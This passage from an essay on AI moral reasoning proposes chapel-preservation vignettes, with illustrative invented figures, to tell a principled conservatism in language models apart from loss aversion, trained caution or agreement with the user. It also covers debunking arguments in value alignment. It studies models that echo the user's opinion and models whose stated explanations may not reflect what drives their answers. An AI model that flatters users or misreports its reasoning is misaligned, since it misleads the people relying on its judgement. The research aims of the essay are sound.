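- To separate conservatism from a trained dislike of drastic action, some versions make the old chapel the drastic choice. It will collapse unless engineers drive permanent steel piles under it this month.
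- Refusals need a category of their own. The chatbots in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) sometimes declined to answer because they had no moral preferences, and the researchers had to ask again. If the researcher counted "that is for the villagers to decide" as a vote for the old chapel, she would create a status quo bias that the model doesn't have.

These are the results that different models might give, with invented figures. Each number is the value above which the model would recommend the new option:

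| What drives the model | Chapel standing | Empty field | Bus shelter standing | What else changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative principle | 110 | 100 | 100 | Little |
| Copied loss aversion | 110 | 100 | 110 | Which chapel the village will "lose" |
| Omission bias | 110 or 90 | 110 or 90 | 110 or 90 | Which option requires action |
| Trained caution | 110 | 100 | 110 | Which option is more drastic |
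| Agreement with the user | 100 | 100 | 100 | The user's opinion |

The omission-biased model chooses an option that requires action only if it is worth over 10 points more than the alternative. It therefore replaces the chapel only if the new one is worth more than 110 when replacing it requires action, but more than 90 is enough when keeping it requires action.

The first row would be good evidence that a model had learned something like Cohen's principle, especially if the premium stayed about the same from story to story. The researcher should include things that few people have written about. A model that repeats what people say may protect chapels and paintings, which many people admire in its training text, and neglect a singing game that exists in only one village. If it gives the game a similar premium once told that the game is valuable for its own sake, it is applying the principle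 to a case it can't have copied.

Comparing the same model before and after its chatbot training, as Cheung and colleagues did, would show where the preference came from. If the preference appears only after that training, along with a reluctance to recommend action of any kind, trained caution is the likelier explanation. If the model already had the preference, it probably came from human text. Human text contains principles as well as biases, so researchers would still need to examine the pattern of the model's answers to tell which it had learned.

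### Why not ask the model for its reasons?

A model can explain why the village should keep its chapel, and may well write that the chapel is more than a vessel of value. But its training text probably includes Cohen's essay, Nebel's replies, and Bostrom and Ord's paper, so it could write a good defence of whichever answer it had given. A parishioner who says much the same thing without having read any philosophy gives better evidence about herself, because she is less likely to be reciting it.

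Models can also shape their explanations to fit their answers. Huang and colleagues, citing work by Miles Turpin and others, note that models may attend selectively to evidence that supports what they have already said. In the experiment with Tenits and Tanas, by contrast, GPT-4o's explanations accurately described the inference it was making, but that inference was wrong.

A model's stated reasons are more useful when treated as predictions to test. If its stated reason for keeping the chapel is that nobody could make another like it, the researcher can change the story so that a builder could make an exact copy. If the model's preference for the existing chapel stays just as strong, the stated reason doesn't explain it.

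She can also adapt Yechiam and Tarabeih's method and have the model read an argument first. In some sessions it would read Cohen's best argument, in some a critic's, and in others a bad argument for either side. A reasonable person might change her mind after reading the good ones. If the bad arguments change the model's answers just as much, its preference depends mainly on what it read last. That wouldn't be surprising, since 43 gamblers influenced these models as much as 10,583 did.

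### Which human judgements should developers teach?

Developers who train a model on human judgements have to choose whose judgements to use. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss how debunking arguments bear on this choice, mainly arguments that cast doubt on people's values because natural selection shaped them. A critic of Cohen could similarly cast doubt on his view by attributing it to loss aversion.

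Dale and Saad suggest that debunking arguments could remove some values from the set that developers aim for, and could also affect whose preferences developers count. For the latter, they give the example of people whose preferences come entirely from discredited beliefs about outsiders.

For old buildings, this would mean keeping the judgements of people who seem to act on a principle. Developers could ask every rater who wants to save an old church the vicar's question about the street lamps, and use only the judgements of those who would happily swap the lamps. With the figures invented for the vicar's petitioners, the share acting on a principle would again rise from 50% to 80%, but the developers would lose half their data.

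This filter has a view of conservatism built into it. It rejects a woman's wish to save the lamp outside her childhood home, though Quigley would call her attachment perfectly reasonable. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* similarly argues that anyone removing biases from models has to decide which ones to keep, and it suggests judging each bias by how well it works in practice. By that standard, Mandler's policy of staying put when two options are hard to compare might be worth keeping, even though a test like *CogBias* could count it as an error.

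Developers could instead hedge. Dale and Saad point out that even an unsound debunking argument can change how confident people should be in a moral view. They favour what they call a parliamentary approach, which gives weight to several moral views. A model trained this way might give the old chapel a small premium, in proportion to the chance that Cohen is right. If the full premium is 10 and that chance is 50%, the model would keep the old chapel unless the new one was worth more than 105.

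Dale and Saad also warn that a model might start using debunking arguments itself and apply them too widely. If developers teach it to reject prejudice against animals because that prejudice grew out of tribal loyalty, it might reject everything else that grew out of tribal loyalty, including justified beliefs about the importance of friends and family. It could drop conservatism just as quickly after reading that loss aversion explains it. This would bring about the loss Ngo describes more quickly, and it too could remove a sound value.

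Hiding the arguments from the model is unlikely to work. Dale and Saad expect the premises to be scattered throughout the training data, and they expect capable systems to find them on the internet anyway. A model that noticed the gap might infer that someone had removed the arguments because they were good. Training a model to accept every debunking argument would be no better, since it would abandon its values whenever someone offered an explanation of where they came from. Dale and Saad consider training it to accept some and reject others, but warn that it could still draw the wrong lesson from its examples. For conservatism, the examples would have to include, at a minimum, an argument that rightly dismisses the heir's reluctance to sell his great-uncle's bonds and one that wrongly dismisses Job's grief for his first ten children.
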